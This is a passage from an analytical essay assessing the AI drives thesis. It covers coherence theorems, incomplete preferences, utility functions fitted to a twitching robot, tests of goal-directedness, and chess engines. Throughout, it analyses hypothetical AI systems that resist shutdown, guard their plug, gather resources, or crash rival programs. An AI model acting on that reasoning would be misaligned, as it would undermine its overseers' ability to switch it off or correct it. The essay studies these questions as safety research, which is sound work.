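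Immunity to money pumps also gives an AI less protection than it seems to. People can exploit even a perfect expected utility maximiser by lying to it, threatening it or knowing more than it does about the stock market. A developer might therefore protect the system better by teaching it about finance than by making its preferences more consistent.

Bales adds that a machine with circular preferences may not want a successor without them. To break the circle, the agent in the table would have to build a successor that lacks one of the agent's preferences. Suppose the successor ranks the chessboard first, the clock second and the book last. It will pay a coin to swap a book for a chessboard. The original agent prefers the book, so by the original agent's preferences, the successor is paying to make things worse.

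Defenders of Omohundro can reply that advanced AI doesn't have to be perfectly consistent, only consistent enough that people can't rely on its mistakes to keep control of it. Bales allows that the argument could show that competition and development push AI systems closer to expected utility maximisation, especially in situations that they often meet or where someone is likely to exploit them. But he also points out that this predicts little until we know something about the utility function, because any behaviour maximises some function, as the AI researcher Rohin Shah and others have argued.

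### An agent that ranks some options neither way

Thornley, whose theorems about shutdown buttons appeared in the last section, challenges the argument's assumption of completeness. His essay *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) disputes a claim he finds in many writings on AI safety, that theorems show an agent will pursue *dominated* strategies unless it acts like an expected utility maximiser. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some way the agent cares about and worse in none. Thornley goes through the cited theorems and finds that none of them supports the claim. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't mention dominated strategies. The complete class theorem does, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive. He also finds that Omohundro overlooks completeness and continuity in his derivation.

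An agent facing two options has to do something, but its preferences can still be incomplete, because lacking a preference isn't always indifference. If you are indifferent between two £10 notes, adding a penny to one makes you prefer it. If you can't choose between a valuable painting and a piano, adding £10 to the painting may still leave you with no preference. Thornley calls this second case a *preferential gap*, and an agent with such gaps has *incomplete preferences*.

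No utility function can represent this gap in the agent's preferences. If having no preference meant equal utility, the painting and the painting with £10 less would both have the same utility as the piano. They would then have the same utility as each other, although the agent prefers to have the £10.

A dealer might try to exploit this. Suppose the agent owns the painting. The dealer offers to swap it for the piano, and the agent knows that he will then offer to return the painting in exchange for the piano and £10. The agent has no preference against either trade, so it might accept both and end up with the painting and £10 less than it started with.

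The agent can avoid this by never choosing an option it likes less than one it has already turned down.

| What the agent does | What it ends up with | Does the rule allow it? |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the painting | Painting | Yes |
| Takes the piano and keeps it | Piano | Yes |
| Takes the piano and swaps it back | Painting, with £10 less | No |

When the agent took the piano, it turned down the chance to have the painting and keep its £10. The rule then forbids it to accept the painting and be £10 poorer, so it keeps the piano. It gives up nothing it wanted, because it never preferred the dealer's last offer to the piano.

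Thornley proves that the rule never makes an agent act against its preferences, provided the agent knows which choices are coming and its strict preferences are transitive. Suppose the agent has turned down A, and the rule now forbids B and makes the agent take C, which it likes less than B. The rule forbids B only because B is worse than A, so by transitivity C is worse than A too. Everything still on offer would be worse than A, and an agent that foresaw this would have taken A.

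The philosopher Johan Gustafsson, whose 2022 book defends money-pump arguments for the axioms, objects that the rule makes the agent care about something irrelevant. By the time the agent chooses between the piano and the painting with £10 less, the original offer is gone, so it has no reason to let that offer affect its choice. Thornley answers that this objection is about what is rational, whereas the argument about AI depends on a prediction of what machines will do. A machine with a good memory could follow the rule even if doing so were irrational. Gustafsson's objection therefore does little to show that machines will have complete preferences.

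Shah replies that there are theorems linking losses to preferences, and proves a simple one, that an agent has no circular preferences if nobody can run a money pump on it. Thornley accepts the result but points out that it doesn't establish completeness. Shah agrees that completeness needs a separate argument, so the two disagree mostly about whether earlier writers made a serious mistake. Thornley has since become less sure that advanced AI will know which trades are coming. If it doesn't, he thinks there may be reason after all to expect its preferences to be transitive.

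The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky asks for an example of a system that powerfully steers the future, avoids dominated strategies and still doesn't look like an expected utility maximiser. A rock has no preferences and nobody can exploit it, but it doesn't count because it isn't capable of anything. His request is fair, but the lack of an example doesn't prove that there can't be one.

### Whether incomplete preferences would last

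An agent that avoids sure losses might still do better by filling its gaps. John Wentworth and David Lorell, in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), argue that it would, using two people who share a pizza and can each veto a change of topping. The pair prefers one topping to another only if both people do, so it has incomplete preferences. Three of the toppings have these utilities:

| Topping | David | John |
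|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

Suppose there are two equally likely situations. In one, they have mushroom and someone offers anchovy, which John vetoes. In the other, they have anchovy and someone offers pepperoni, which David vetoes. They end up with mushroom half the time and anchovy half the time. If they agree beforehand not to use these vetoes, they instead end up with anchovy half the time and pepperoni half the time.

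David: from 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2 to 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 2.5

John: from 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 to 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2

The agreement benefits both of them and gives the pair a complete ranking: pepperoni, then anchovy, then mushroom. When the two situations aren't equally likely, Wentworth and Lorell let chance decide whether each person gives up a veto, so that the overall probability of anchovy stays the same. They conclude that systems with incomplete preferences have an incentive to complete them. They present this as a sketch and accept that it may fail if the two people expect different offers.

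Thornley replies that the pair loses out because it vetoes each unwelcome change without looking ahead. An agent that could foresee getting pepperoni would accept anchovy on the way to it, without needing to complete its preferences. An agent that couldn't look ahead wouldn't know what it was missing, so it would have no reason to change its preferences. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that a designer, or the training process, could complete a short-sighted agent's preferences for it. Thornley accepts that this could happen, but the designer could also choose to leave them incomplete.

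Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) gives a more general answer. Petersen's agent compares whole plans, each of which specifies what it would do in every situation that might arise. It rejects any plan that is worse than another and may follow any of the rest. Petersen proves that such an agent never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when it is uncertain what will happen. In the pizza example, the agent would reject the plan to veto both changes, because accepting both is better for David and for John.

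Petersen also considers whether an agent that keeps following its past choices will gradually turn into an ordinary maximiser. His example is a mule that can't rank hay against water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but this doesn't mean it preferred hay all along. Unexpected options are harder to deal with, because the agent didn't include them in its plan. In the cases Petersen analyses, new options can fill some of the gaps in the agent's ranking, but some options always remain unranked.

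Another reply is that a complete ranking is simpler. For any capable agent with gaps in its preferences, someone could build a similar agent that fills the gaps, and it wouldn't need a special rule or a memory of what it had turned down. This suggests that training might produce complete preferences more easily, but that is an empirical claim, which the theorem can't establish.

### What language models' choices look like

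Researchers have begun to test these properties in language models, which nobody designed as expected utility maximisers. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found very few circular preferences when models chose between investment portfolios. On a scale where 1 means none, the small model Qwen 3 (8B) scored lowest, at 0.957, while Llama 3.1 (70B) and OpenAI's frontier models scored 1. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes concerning religions, animals, countries and policies. A single utility ranking for each model and topic predicted 94.4% of the choices held back for testing.

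Other tests found less consistency. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) argues that fitting a utility function to a fixed list of choices is too easy a test, and that real values should extend sensibly to new cases. It tested whether models more often chose the higher steps in series of statements that varied by degrees. Models were less consistent than Mazeika and colleagues had claimed in 2025, and whether a model reasoned before answering mattered more than its size. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) gave models 12 sets of moral dilemmas that differed in severity and order of presentation. A single ranking of moral principles fitted most of the models' choices, but no model was consistent across all 12 sets.

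Noise might explain some of this, since a model with one stable ranking could still slip occasionally. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tests that explanation. If a model with one ranking and random noise of the usual kind chooses A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, it should choose A over C at least 80% of the time. The models broke this condition more often than noise could explain, and several rankings predicted their choices better than one. But *Do large language models rank moral values?* found little sign that models switch between several consistent rankings, so the two papers disagree about what causes the inconsistency.

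Testing for completeness is harder. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) asks each question twice with the options in reverse order, and counts it as a violation if the model changes its choice or says it can't decide. But a model that is exactly indifferent might also change its choice. To detect a preferential gap, a researcher would have to improve one option slightly and see whether the model still had no settled preference.

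These results show that training can produce fairly consistent choices without anyone writing down a utility function. They don't test Omohundro's mechanism directly, because the models didn't rewrite themselves to remove their own weaknesses. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* also found a gap between the models' fitted utilities and their behaviour, so consistent choices may not guide what a model does.

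### What remains of the argument

AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) concludes that coherence arguments don't show that advanced AI must satisfy the axioms or have goals, but do suggest some pressure in that direction on systems that are already somewhat goal-directed. The pressure should be strongest where a system keeps losing something it values through circular choices and can easily stop. It is much weaker for completeness and continuity, which an agent can violate without suffering a sure loss. Omohundro's claim about systems of every design therefore lacks the proof he thought the theorem provided.

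The drives don't depend on that proof, however. The agent that can't choose between a painting and a piano would still rather have either than nothing, and it can have neither if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to stay on despite the gap in its preferences. A gap removes this reason only if it is between staying on and being switched off, which is why Thornley wants to train agents to have no preference between longer and shorter futures.

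## What "maximiser" means, and when the claim becomes trivial

The agent with the painting and the piano has a reason to stay on only because it wants something, so anyone who applies the argument to a real machine has to show that the machine wants something too. This is hard to show because an observer can describe anything a machine does as the pursuit of some goal. Critics argue that defenders of the AI drives thesis use this loose sense of "goal" when they claim that the thesis covers every capable system, but a stricter sense when they derive the drives.

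### The dilemma

*Why would an AI try to figure out its goals?*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, contains an early version of the objection. The opening post questions Omohundro's claim that a self-improving system will write down its goals to avoid losing them. In its example, programmers build an AI out of many small tricks that happen to produce intelligent decisions. An onlooker could describe the AI as having goals, but it contains no statement of them and has no obvious reason to keep them stable. The poster suspects that people expect otherwise because they have a word for goals and enjoy working out their own.

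A critic in the discussion replies that Omohundro's claim is true only in the way that "P implies P" is. The critic says Omohundro imagines an entity with certain properties and then shows that it has them, which gives no reason to think that anyone will build it. A defender points out that Omohundro meant his argument to cover any sufficiently powerful system, whatever its design. The critic answers that more power wouldn't turn any existing program into the chess robot, and that someone would have to build a completely different system to get one.

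The critic objects that Omohundro's robot puts unlimited effort into a single goal, which nothing real does. A person who wants dinner and has an empty cupboard, for example, won't murder the man next door and fry his liver. The critic compares drawing conclusions about real machines from this robot to measuring how fast air accelerates during a sneeze and concluding that the sneezer will blow the Earth out of its orbit within thirty seconds.

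The defender thinks that people refrain from crime mainly because prison would interfere with their other goals. A limit on what someone will do is much like a penalty in a utility function. A person who won't kill for dinner may be maximising a function whose value falls far more from a killing than it rises from a dinner. The defender counts plants as maximisers too, since they act so as to leave as many offspring as they can. The critic asks what this definition excludes, since even a leaf in the wind maximises how closely it follows the path given by the laws of physics. If a leaf is a maximiser, calling an AI one doesn't help predict what it will do.

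The critic therefore allows the defender either a theory of maximisers that covers the systems we see around us or a theory that yields the drives, but not both in one argument. The argument that the critic rules out goes like this:

1. Every capable system is a maximiser.
2. Maximisers protect themselves and gather resources.
3. So every capable system will protect itself and gather resources.

The conclusion seems to follow only if "maximiser" changes its meaning between the lines. If it means an as-if maximiser, line 1 is true but line 2 is false, because stones and leaves are as-if maximisers and do neither. If it means a single-goal planner, line 2 is plausible but line 1 is false, because a chess engine is capable but isn't a single-goal planner.

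The defender's best reply is that optimisation is a tool for modelling things, not a theory about them, and that a tool should be general. For example, if we know that water optimises for getting downhill quickly, we can predict that it will be lower down later. But that prediction depends on knowing which quantity the water minimises. If we knew only that the water was optimising something, we couldn't predict whether it would end up in the valley or on the hilltop. The AI drives thesis is meant to predict behaviour without knowledge of the goal, so the example supports the critic.

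Omohundro's paper doesn't assume that everything is a maximiser, because it restricts "artificial intelligence" to systems that have goals and try to accomplish them by acting in the world. This definition excludes the leaf, but the thesis then depends on which machines have such goals, and the paper doesn't provide a way to tell.

The drives also require less than the critic assumes. A person who won't kill for dinner will still get out of the way of a bus on the walk to the shop, and will take some money along, and neither requires unlimited effort or a single goal. A robot with several goals could weigh whether charging its battery was worthwhile, just as the chess robot weighed whether resisting shutdown was. The dilemma is therefore a strong objection to the claim that a machine of any design will go to extremes, but a much weaker one to the claim that a machine with ordinary, limited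 aims will take easy steps to stay in operation.

### A utility function for a robot that only twitches

In 2018, Rohin Shah made precise the claim that every behaviour maximises something. Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, sets out his argument before disputing it. Take any system and write down everything it does. Then define a utility function over whole histories of the world:

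U(history) = 1 if the history is exactly the one the system produces, and 0 otherwise

The utility function U assigns 1 to what the system actually did and 0 to anything else it might have done, so the system is a perfect maximiser of U no matter what it did.

Consider a robot whose program makes it twitch left, right, right and left over four seconds. The roboticist pulls the plug after two seconds. The function that fits this robot gives these utilities:

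| What the robot might do | History | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Twitch as usual until it loses power | Left, right, off, off | 1 |
| Move the plug out of reach, then twitch | Move plug, right, right, left | 0 |
| Twitch once, then fetch a spare battery | Left, fetch battery, right, left | 0 |
| Rewrite its program so that it always twitches right | Rewrite, right, right, right | 0 |

None of the drives follows from this function. Protecting itself, collecting power, changing its program and guarding the program against changes would all take the robot's time away from the twitches that the function rewards, so the robot scores highest by letting the roboticist unplug it.

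Uncertainty doesn't change the result. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the roboticist pulls the plug. We can give a utility of 1 to every history in which the robot makes the programmed twitch in each second for which it has power, and 0 to every other history. Then the options compare like this:

Leave the plug alone: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 1

Guard the plug: 0

The result depends on the score being all or nothing. Suppose the function instead gave one point for each second of programmed twitching, and the robot had 1,000 seconds of twitching ahead of it. If guarding the plug took 20 seconds and removed the 10% chance of losing everything, the robot would score 980 points by guarding it and 900 on average by leaving it alone. A robot that maximised this function would therefore guard the plug, like Omohundro's chess robot but with twitches in place of wins. The robot that only twitches never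 guards anything, so it isn't maximising this function.

Both of these utility functions are about twitching, but only one leads to self-protection. To find out whether a machine has the drives, we need to know what kind of function describes it, not just that it maximises one. The common worry that a powerful AI with a slightly wrong utility function would cause a disaster also depends on the kind of function. The worry makes sense for functions that reward more and more of something. But if a function of ones and zeros wrongly approves a single history in which somebody stubs a toe, the mistake does almost no harm.

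Allowing only utility functions that depend on the state of the world at a given moment, and not on how it got there, would rule out the twitching robot, but it would also rule out some ordinary human preferences. Grace's example is someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The traveller ends up back at the start with less money, like the victim of a money pump, but wanted to spend some time in Paris and did. People care about how things happen as well as how they end, so a theory of maximisers that covers people has to allow preferences over whole histories. Nothing in such a theory excludes the twitching robot's preferences.

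### Simple goals and simple machines

The defender in the LessWrong discussion also proposes listing goals in order of simplicity, starting with the simplest. There are infinitely many possible goals, so a claim about most of them depends on how we list them. For example, half of the whole numbers are even if we list them as 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on. If we list two odd numbers before each even one (1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4 and so on), every number still appears exactly once, but only about a third of any long stretch of the list is even. The defender expects a wide range of the simplest goals to lead to much the same drives.

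This would push the twitching robot's function far down the list, since stating it means writing out every twitch. But the critic replies that people and other existing agents don't have simple goals in this sense either, so the list would describe only Omohundro's robot well. The essay *Against Instrumental Convergence* makes the related point that a utility function fitted to an agent without explicit goals just encodes how the agent decides. Such a function is at least as complicated as the agent, so nobody can draw simple conclusions from its existence.

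Random behaviour is another problem for ordering goals by simplicity. Suppose a robot tosses a coin to decide whether to twitch left or right. After 1,000 twitches, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, and nearly all of them take about 1,000 binary digits to write down. A utility function that picks out the robot's actual sequence will almost certainly be about that long, and it gets longer with every twitch, even though the robot is about as simple as a machine can be. Ordering goals by simplicity therefore doesn't put simple machines first, and anyone who claims that "most" utility functions lead to the drives has to say how they are counting. If the list contains one function for each possible sequence of twitches, nearly all the functions on it describe robots without drives.

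A defender could instead describe a partly random agent as wanting something simple but acting at random 5% of the time. Or the defender could use a utility function that depends on how an action was chosen, giving a point for each action chosen by a coin toss. That function is short, and the coin-tossing robot maximises it. But a defender who adds such details for every kind of machine ends up describing how each machine works, and the utility functions add nothing to that description.

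*Against Instrumental Convergence* counts minds instead of goals. If we searched at random for a program that could run a paperclip factory, the essay argues, we would mostly find programs that ran it just well enough to pass our test. After passing, a program might shut down or run an empty loop. Some possible program would turn the universe into paperclips, but the essay argues that such programs would probably be rare. A commenter objects that a claim about random programs means little until someone specifies how likely each program is to be drawn, because some choice of probabilities will support any answer. The essay's writer suggests drawing short programs more often than long ones and keeping only those that pass the test.

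Nobody has carried out this draw, and developers don't choose programs that way. As another commenter points out, they look for programs that achieve things. As the essay admits, the short programs that pass a hard test might also be planners.

In the most useful reply in that discussion, a commenter argues, without relying on counting, that an agent can show instrumental convergence without a utility function, as long as it plans backwards from outcomes. A program that models a possible future and works out how to reach it can find that more power would let it reach many more futures. This claim is about how the program chooses, so it doesn't fit programs like the twitching robot, which doesn't model futures at all.

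The essay answers with the example of a chess program that plans backwards from checkmate but considers only chess moves, so it never finds a plan that involves its plug or its opponent's coffee. Planning backwards therefore isn't enough without a wide enough world model. The essay also points out that a machine could understand that destroying the Earth would yield paperclips and still not do it, because understanding a consequence doesn't require acting on it.

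### Whether consistency pushes machines towards goals

Grace agrees that a creature twitching on the ground could be maximising something, but she doesn't think it follows that the pressure towards consistent preferences has no effect on what creatures do. Shah's construction shows only that no behaviour is impossible for a maximiser, and a pressure can make some behaviour more likely without ruling out the rest. Finding a utility function that fits a creature's behaviour also doesn't show that the creature has those preferences.

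She illustrates this with two parked cars. In one, a couple are enjoying sitting together. In the other, one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. Both cars are standing still, so a function that rewards standing still fits both equally well. But we would expect the second couple to settle their argument eventually and drive off, so knowing what is going on inside a car helps to predict what it will do.

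Her other example is an assistant program that buys its owner a gym membership.

| Step | Weekly price | What the owner gets |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the basic membership | $5 | The gym |
| Upgrades | $7 | The gym and morning classes |
| Accepts a discount for evenings only | $6 | The gym in the evenings |

The owner now pays a dollar a week more than at the start and can use the gym less. Some utility functions would make this sensible, such as one that values talking to the sales program or agreeing to things. But suppose the program really prefers its owner to have a gym membership, a better membership and more money, and weighs these differently each time it compares them. Then by its own preferences it is wasting $52 a year, so it has a reason to change, and its makers have the same reason to change it.

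Grace then argues that changes of this kind usually make a system more goal-directed. She expects a system that sorts out its preferences to end up close to where it began. If it has been treating a red ball as worth anything from ten to fifteen blue ones, it is more likely to settle on twelve than to develop an unrelated desire. It will also get more done, just as a company with one chief executive gets more done than one that keeps switching between three with different plans. A system that starts out caring about money or clicks will probably pursue them more shrewdly. There are very few ways for it to become a system that wants only to perform one exact series of twitches.

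This convincingly answers anyone who thinks Shah's construction makes consistency irrelevant, but it doesn't restore the claim about systems of every design. Grace says the argument may not apply to a creature with nothing like preferences inside it. The creature, or whoever makes it, also needs a way to notice and correct the inconsistency. And some odd preferences are consistent. A system that values a red ball at fifteen blue ones on Tuesdays and ten on other days has no internal pressure to change, though an owner who wouldn't pay $13 for a red ball may well change it after finding that it paid $15 on a Tuesday.

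She doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure is. It hasn't made people consistent in hundreds of thousands of years, although a machine may be able to change itself much more easily than a species can.

A system can also become more goal-directed without acquiring the drives. If the assistant program stops wasting a dollar a week of its owner's money on gym memberships, it is no closer to protecting its power supply. To have a reason to protect it, the program would have to care about memberships it hasn't arranged yet and understand that it can't arrange them while it is off. Grace's argument gives us more reason to expect that a system will effectively pursue what it already cares about, but whether it acquires the drives still depends on what that is.

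### What training removes

A more practical reply to Shah is that training would remove an AI's strange preferences about histories. Developers usually score a system on its results, so a system that runs in circles gets a low score even if running in circles is what it prefers. Natural selection has worked on animals in the same way. On this view, the twitching robot tells us nothing about the machines people will build.

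This is a good explanation of why trained systems seldom waste effort in obvious ways. But the argument for the drives needs two claims, first that the system cares about outcomes, and second that a highly capable system that cares about outcomes will protect itself and gather resources. Shah's construction is a reason not to assume the first claim just because a system is capable. The point about training is the kind of evidence for that claim that Shah said was missing, so it doesn't undermine his objection. Shah himself thinks that people are likely to build goal-directed systems, and denies only that a theorem about consistent preferences shows this.

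The strength of the evidence depends on what the training included. Suppose developers train two delivery robots. One plans how to get each parcel to its door. The other has only habits, such as turning left at the bakery and ringing the bell at a blue gate. If each delivers 95 parcels out of 100, training would not favour either one, although only the planner could have a reason to protect itself.

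Now suppose that in 20 of the 100 runs someone reaches for the robot's switch, and a robot that loses power delivers nothing. The robot with habits is switched off in all 20 and delivers 95% of the other 80 parcels, which is 76. The planner still delivers 95 if it steps out of reach. Training now favours avoiding being switched off, but it can produce this behaviour by adding one more habit to the robot with habits, backing away from an outstretched hand. That robot still wouldn't try to prevent someone from switching it off by radio.

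In the comments on *Against Instrumental Convergence*, its author makes a similar distinction between the training process and the system it produces. The process has a function to maximise, but the finished neural network needn't contain one. If training includes shutdowns that lower the score, the network will resist shutdown, though perhaps only in situations that came up in training. The author thinks resistance is unlikely if training includes no such shutdowns. Another commenter replies that nobody can be sure of excluding them.

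Habits are less likely to be enough when the tasks are long and varied. A robot that always walks the same route can memorise it, but one that has to cope with closed roads, floods and customers who have moved house does better if it can work out the consequences of its actions. In *Why would an AI try to figure out its goals*, one participant finds it hard to imagine how an agent could do many different difficult things in a complex environment without forming goals and subgoals. Developers already score AI systems on whether they reach a checkable result, such as a correct answer or a program that passes its tests, so the reply from training is the strongest answer to Shah. That reply also narrows the claim from every capable system to systems trained in a certain way, and researchers can check the narrower claim.

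### Definitions that something can fail to meet

A definition of "maximiser" can support a prediction only if it excludes some systems and doesn't include the drives themselves. One participant in the LessWrong discussion proposes a definition that meets only the first requirement. It defines an agent as something whose actions steer the future towards its goals. An agent's own future design is one of the things it can most easily steer, so if it let its successor steer the future somewhere else, we would have been wrong to call it an agent with the original goals. Goal preservation then follows, but only because a machine whose goals drift no longer counts as an agent with those goals. Critics make a similar objection to some definitions of power.

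The participant also infers that an agent has to work out what its goals are to build a successor that shares them. Another participant replies that you can write down a composite number without knowing any of its factors. Similarly, a system could build a successor with similar goals, for instance by copying itself, without stating what those goals are.

*Discovering Agents* (Zachary Kenton and colleagues, 2022) proposes a causal test for agency. It defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world in a different way. To apply the test, a researcher has to change what the actions do and see whether the system then acts differently.

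Suppose we swap the wires to a coffee robot's wheels, so that the command for left now turns it right. If it corrects itself and still reaches the café, it was turning left in order to get there. The twitching robot keeps sending the same commands, so its twitches are reversed. A leaf cannot respond to a change in what its movements lead to. The test therefore distinguishes these systems, although Shah's construction counts each of them as maximising some function.

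Whether a system passes Kenton's test can depend on how long we wait and what we count as part of the system. A robot with a fixed program may drive into a wall after we swap its wires, but if its developers then retrain it, it will reach the café again. The robot alone fails the test, while the robot together with its training process passes. Similarly, bees store honey for the winter without knowing that winter is coming. The LessWrong critic concludes that the bees aren't goal-directed, and the defender concludes that evolution has optimised them to make more bees. Under Kenton's test they can both be right, because the critic is describing the bees alone and the defender is describing the bees together with the evolution that shaped them.

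Matt MacDermott and colleagues measure goal-directedness by prediction in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, from 2024. They ask how much better we can predict what a system does if we suppose that it is pursuing a particular goal, more or less reliably, than if we suppose that it picks at random. Suppose a robot chooses between two doors again and again, and each time someone puts coffee behind one of them at random. The robot picks the door with the coffee 90% of the time. The best prediction gives that door a probability of 0.9, while random choice gives each door 0.5. On a logarithmic scale, the improvement per choice is:

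0.9 × log₂(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1 / 0.5) ≈ 0.53

A robot that always found the coffee would score 1, and one that tossed a coin would score 0. A robot that always went left would also score 0, because the coffee is on the left only half the time. But it would score 1 if we supposed its goal was to go left, so a score is always relative to a goal or set of goals.

Shah's construction can make this score trivial too. If we allow any utility function over histories, the one that rewards exactly the twitching robot's programmed movements predicts its behaviour perfectly, and the robot gets the highest possible score. Researchers can avoid this by deciding beforehand which goals to consider, and limiting them to things in the world that the system's actions might affect, such as who ends up with the coffee. They then have to defend their choice of goals, but the choice is explicit, and a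 system can score badly.

Neither test looks for the drives, so we can use the tests to predict the drives without arguing in a circle. A researcher could estimate what a robot is after in a building with no off switch, and check that its behaviour adapts when its actions have different effects. The researcher would then add a switch and vary how many deliveries the robot must give up to avoid it. Suppose the robot seems to want to deliver as many cups of coffee as it can. If it also understands the switch, it should avoid shutdown when that means losing one cup and accept it when that means losing fifty, just as the chess robot resisted only above a certain chance of shutdown. If it ignored the switch however few cups it would lose by avoiding it, then either it didn't understand the switch or it cared about something besides coffee. Researchers could run more experiments to find out which.

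A high score alone isn't enough to predict the drives. A chess engine's moves are easy to predict if we assume it is trying to win, and it would play differently if the rules changed, provided its search used the new rules. But it doesn't meet the other conditions for the drives, because the game doesn't include the possibility of the engine being unplugged.

Many AI agents fit neither of the narrower kinds of maximiser well. An agent that browses the web and runs commands on a computer has far more options than a chess engine, but this doesn't make it a planner that pursues one quantity without limit. The table alone isn't enough to assess such a system, so someone has to check each of the conditions.

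| Kind of maximiser | What falls under it | Do the drives follow? |
|---|---|---|
| As-if maximiser | Everything, including stones, leaves, people and the twitching robot | No. The description fits systems with the drives and systems without them equally well |
| Task-bound maximiser | Chess engines and other programs that search a fixed set of states and moves | Not outside the task. Inside it, the program may protect whatever helps it win, such as a queen |
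| Single-goal planner | Omohundro's chess robot and other idealised agents | Yes, if its goal is unfinished, it can act on the switch or gather resources, and doing so is worth the cost |

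## What chess programs, animals and people actually do

Chess engines are an obvious place to look for the drives because they have one simple goal and achieve it better than any person. Stockfish, a free engine, had an estimated rating of about 3,650 in November 2026. No person has ever reached 2,900, though the two rating scales aren't strictly comparable. Yet Stockfish does nothing to stop users from closing it.

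### How a chess engine chooses a move

An engine stores a position as a short record of which piece stands on each square, whose turn it is, and a few other facts the rules depend on, such as whether each king may still castle. From this record it lists the legal moves, typically about 30. It works out the position after each move, then the opponent's possible replies, then its own answers to those, and so on. It can rarely follow every line to the end of the game, so it stops at some depth and scores each position there with an evaluation function, which in Stockfish is a small neural network.

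The engine assumes that its opponent will choose whichever reply is worst for it. Here is a search that looks one move ahead for each player, with scores in pawns:

| Engine's move | Score after first reply | Score after second reply | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3 | −1 | −1 |
| B | +1 | +0.5 | +0.5 |

Move A could lead to the best result, but the engine plays B because the opponent would answer A with the second reply, worth −1. If the engine examines B first, it can stop examining A once it finds that reply, because A can no longer be the better move. This shortcut, called alpha–beta pruning, saves a great deal of computation.

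If each position has 30 legal moves, a chess engine looking four moves ahead (two for each player) reaches 30⁴ = 810,000 positions, and one looking six ahead reaches 729 million. Ideal pruning cuts the number to roughly its square root, so each further move multiplies the work by about 5.5. A thousand times as much computing power would let the engine look about four moves further ahead. With unlimited power, it could search to the end of the game and play perfectly.

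However deep a chess engine searches, every position it considers consists of pieces on 64 squares. These positions don't represent the engine's power supply, money or other computers, so the engine never compares a future in which someone unplugs it with one in which nobody does. Engines do manage some resources. In a timed game, an engine divides its thinking time between moves, following rules its programmers wrote, but it has no move that would get it more time or a faster processor.

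### Whether the goal or the design sets the limit

The AI researcher Jan Broersen thinks this refutes Omohundro. In the Responsible Intelligent Systems essay, he argues that designers give a chess program a space to search and a method for searching it, and that the program's goal has meaning only within that space. Checkmate is a property of chess positions, so nothing outside chess can count as a way to achieve it. He applies this argument to neural networks and evolutionary methods too, because he sees them as different ways to find good moves in the same space. He doesn't think programs have goals, strictly speaking, but he accepts that designers find it useful to talk as if they did.

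Broersen expects the reply that a program could have a wider search space, but he thinks this begs the question. If we teach chess to a military drone that can identify and kill combatants, we shouldn't be surprised when it kills its opponent.

He is right about chess programs, but the drone is very close to what Omohundro had in mind, which was a robot that can already act outside the game. The two writers could agree about how an engine and the robot would each behave and still disagree about which one resembles the AI that people will build.

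A participant in *Why would an AI try to figure out its goals?* attributes the difference to the machine's architecture. A general AI told to win at chess has the same goal as a chess engine, but it is more likely to find ways to win that its designers didn't intend, because it thinks more flexibly and takes in more of the world. Another participant points out that engines can't model anything off the board or change themselves so that they could. A third suggests that people would probably give them that ability, since anyone who owned a superintelligent chess program would want to use it for other work.

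This reply answers the chess engine counterexample by narrowing the thesis. If "sufficiently capable" means very good at a task, chess engines are a clear counterexample. Defenders in the discussion say that it has to mean generally intelligent. In that case the thesis doesn't apply to narrow programs, however strong, and the good behaviour of chess engines is no evidence about more general systems.

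Broersen also doubts that anyone could define a search space as general as human thought, because it would have to be infinite in so many dimensions. This doubt is reasonable when designers must describe the space in advance, but a language model that writes commands for a computer doesn't need such a description. Its designers let it write any command, and they may learn only afterwards which ones were useful.

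An engine could also take resources from other programs without representing them or planning to take anything. For example, it might learn by trial and error how quickly to expand its search. If it expands very fast early in the game, the computer may run short of memory, and the operating system may close other programs to free some. The engine then has more memory and plays better, so training reinforces the fast start. In a real case, an evolutionary algorithm playing tic-tac-toe learned to make the board so large that rival programs crashed when they tried to process it.

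### Instrumental goals on the board

Within the game, chess engines gather material, keep their pieces mobile and protect their king, all of which help with almost any plan. Programmers used to write many of these preferences into the evaluation function by hand, but a neural network can learn them from examples.

*To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that chess engines rediscovered many of the openings that people already played. Like people, they try to control the centre. Human players learned fairly modest lessons from them, such as being a little more willing to give up pawns to restrict an opponent's mobility. Minds with very different origins have therefore settled on similar intermediate goals in chess.

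They all share the final goal of winning, however, whereas instrumental convergence is about agents with different final goals. To look for it on a chessboard, we have to vary what a player wants:

| Final goal | Does an extra queen help? | Does it help to avoid being checkmated? |
|---|---|---|
| Win | Usually | Yes |
| Draw | Usually | Yes |
| Promote a pawn to a knight | Usually | Yes, until the pawn promotes |
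| Keep a bishop on its first square for 40 moves | Usually | Yes, for 40 moves |
| Lose as quickly as possible | Rarely | No |

Checkmate acts like an off switch in this table because it ends the game, and with it any chance of achieving an unfinished goal. A player who wants to promote a pawn therefore has to guard a king it doesn't otherwise care about. The table covers only five goals, and a queen would be useless for some others, such as playing one exact sequence of moves. But the pattern doesn't depend on a player wanting material or safety for its own sake.

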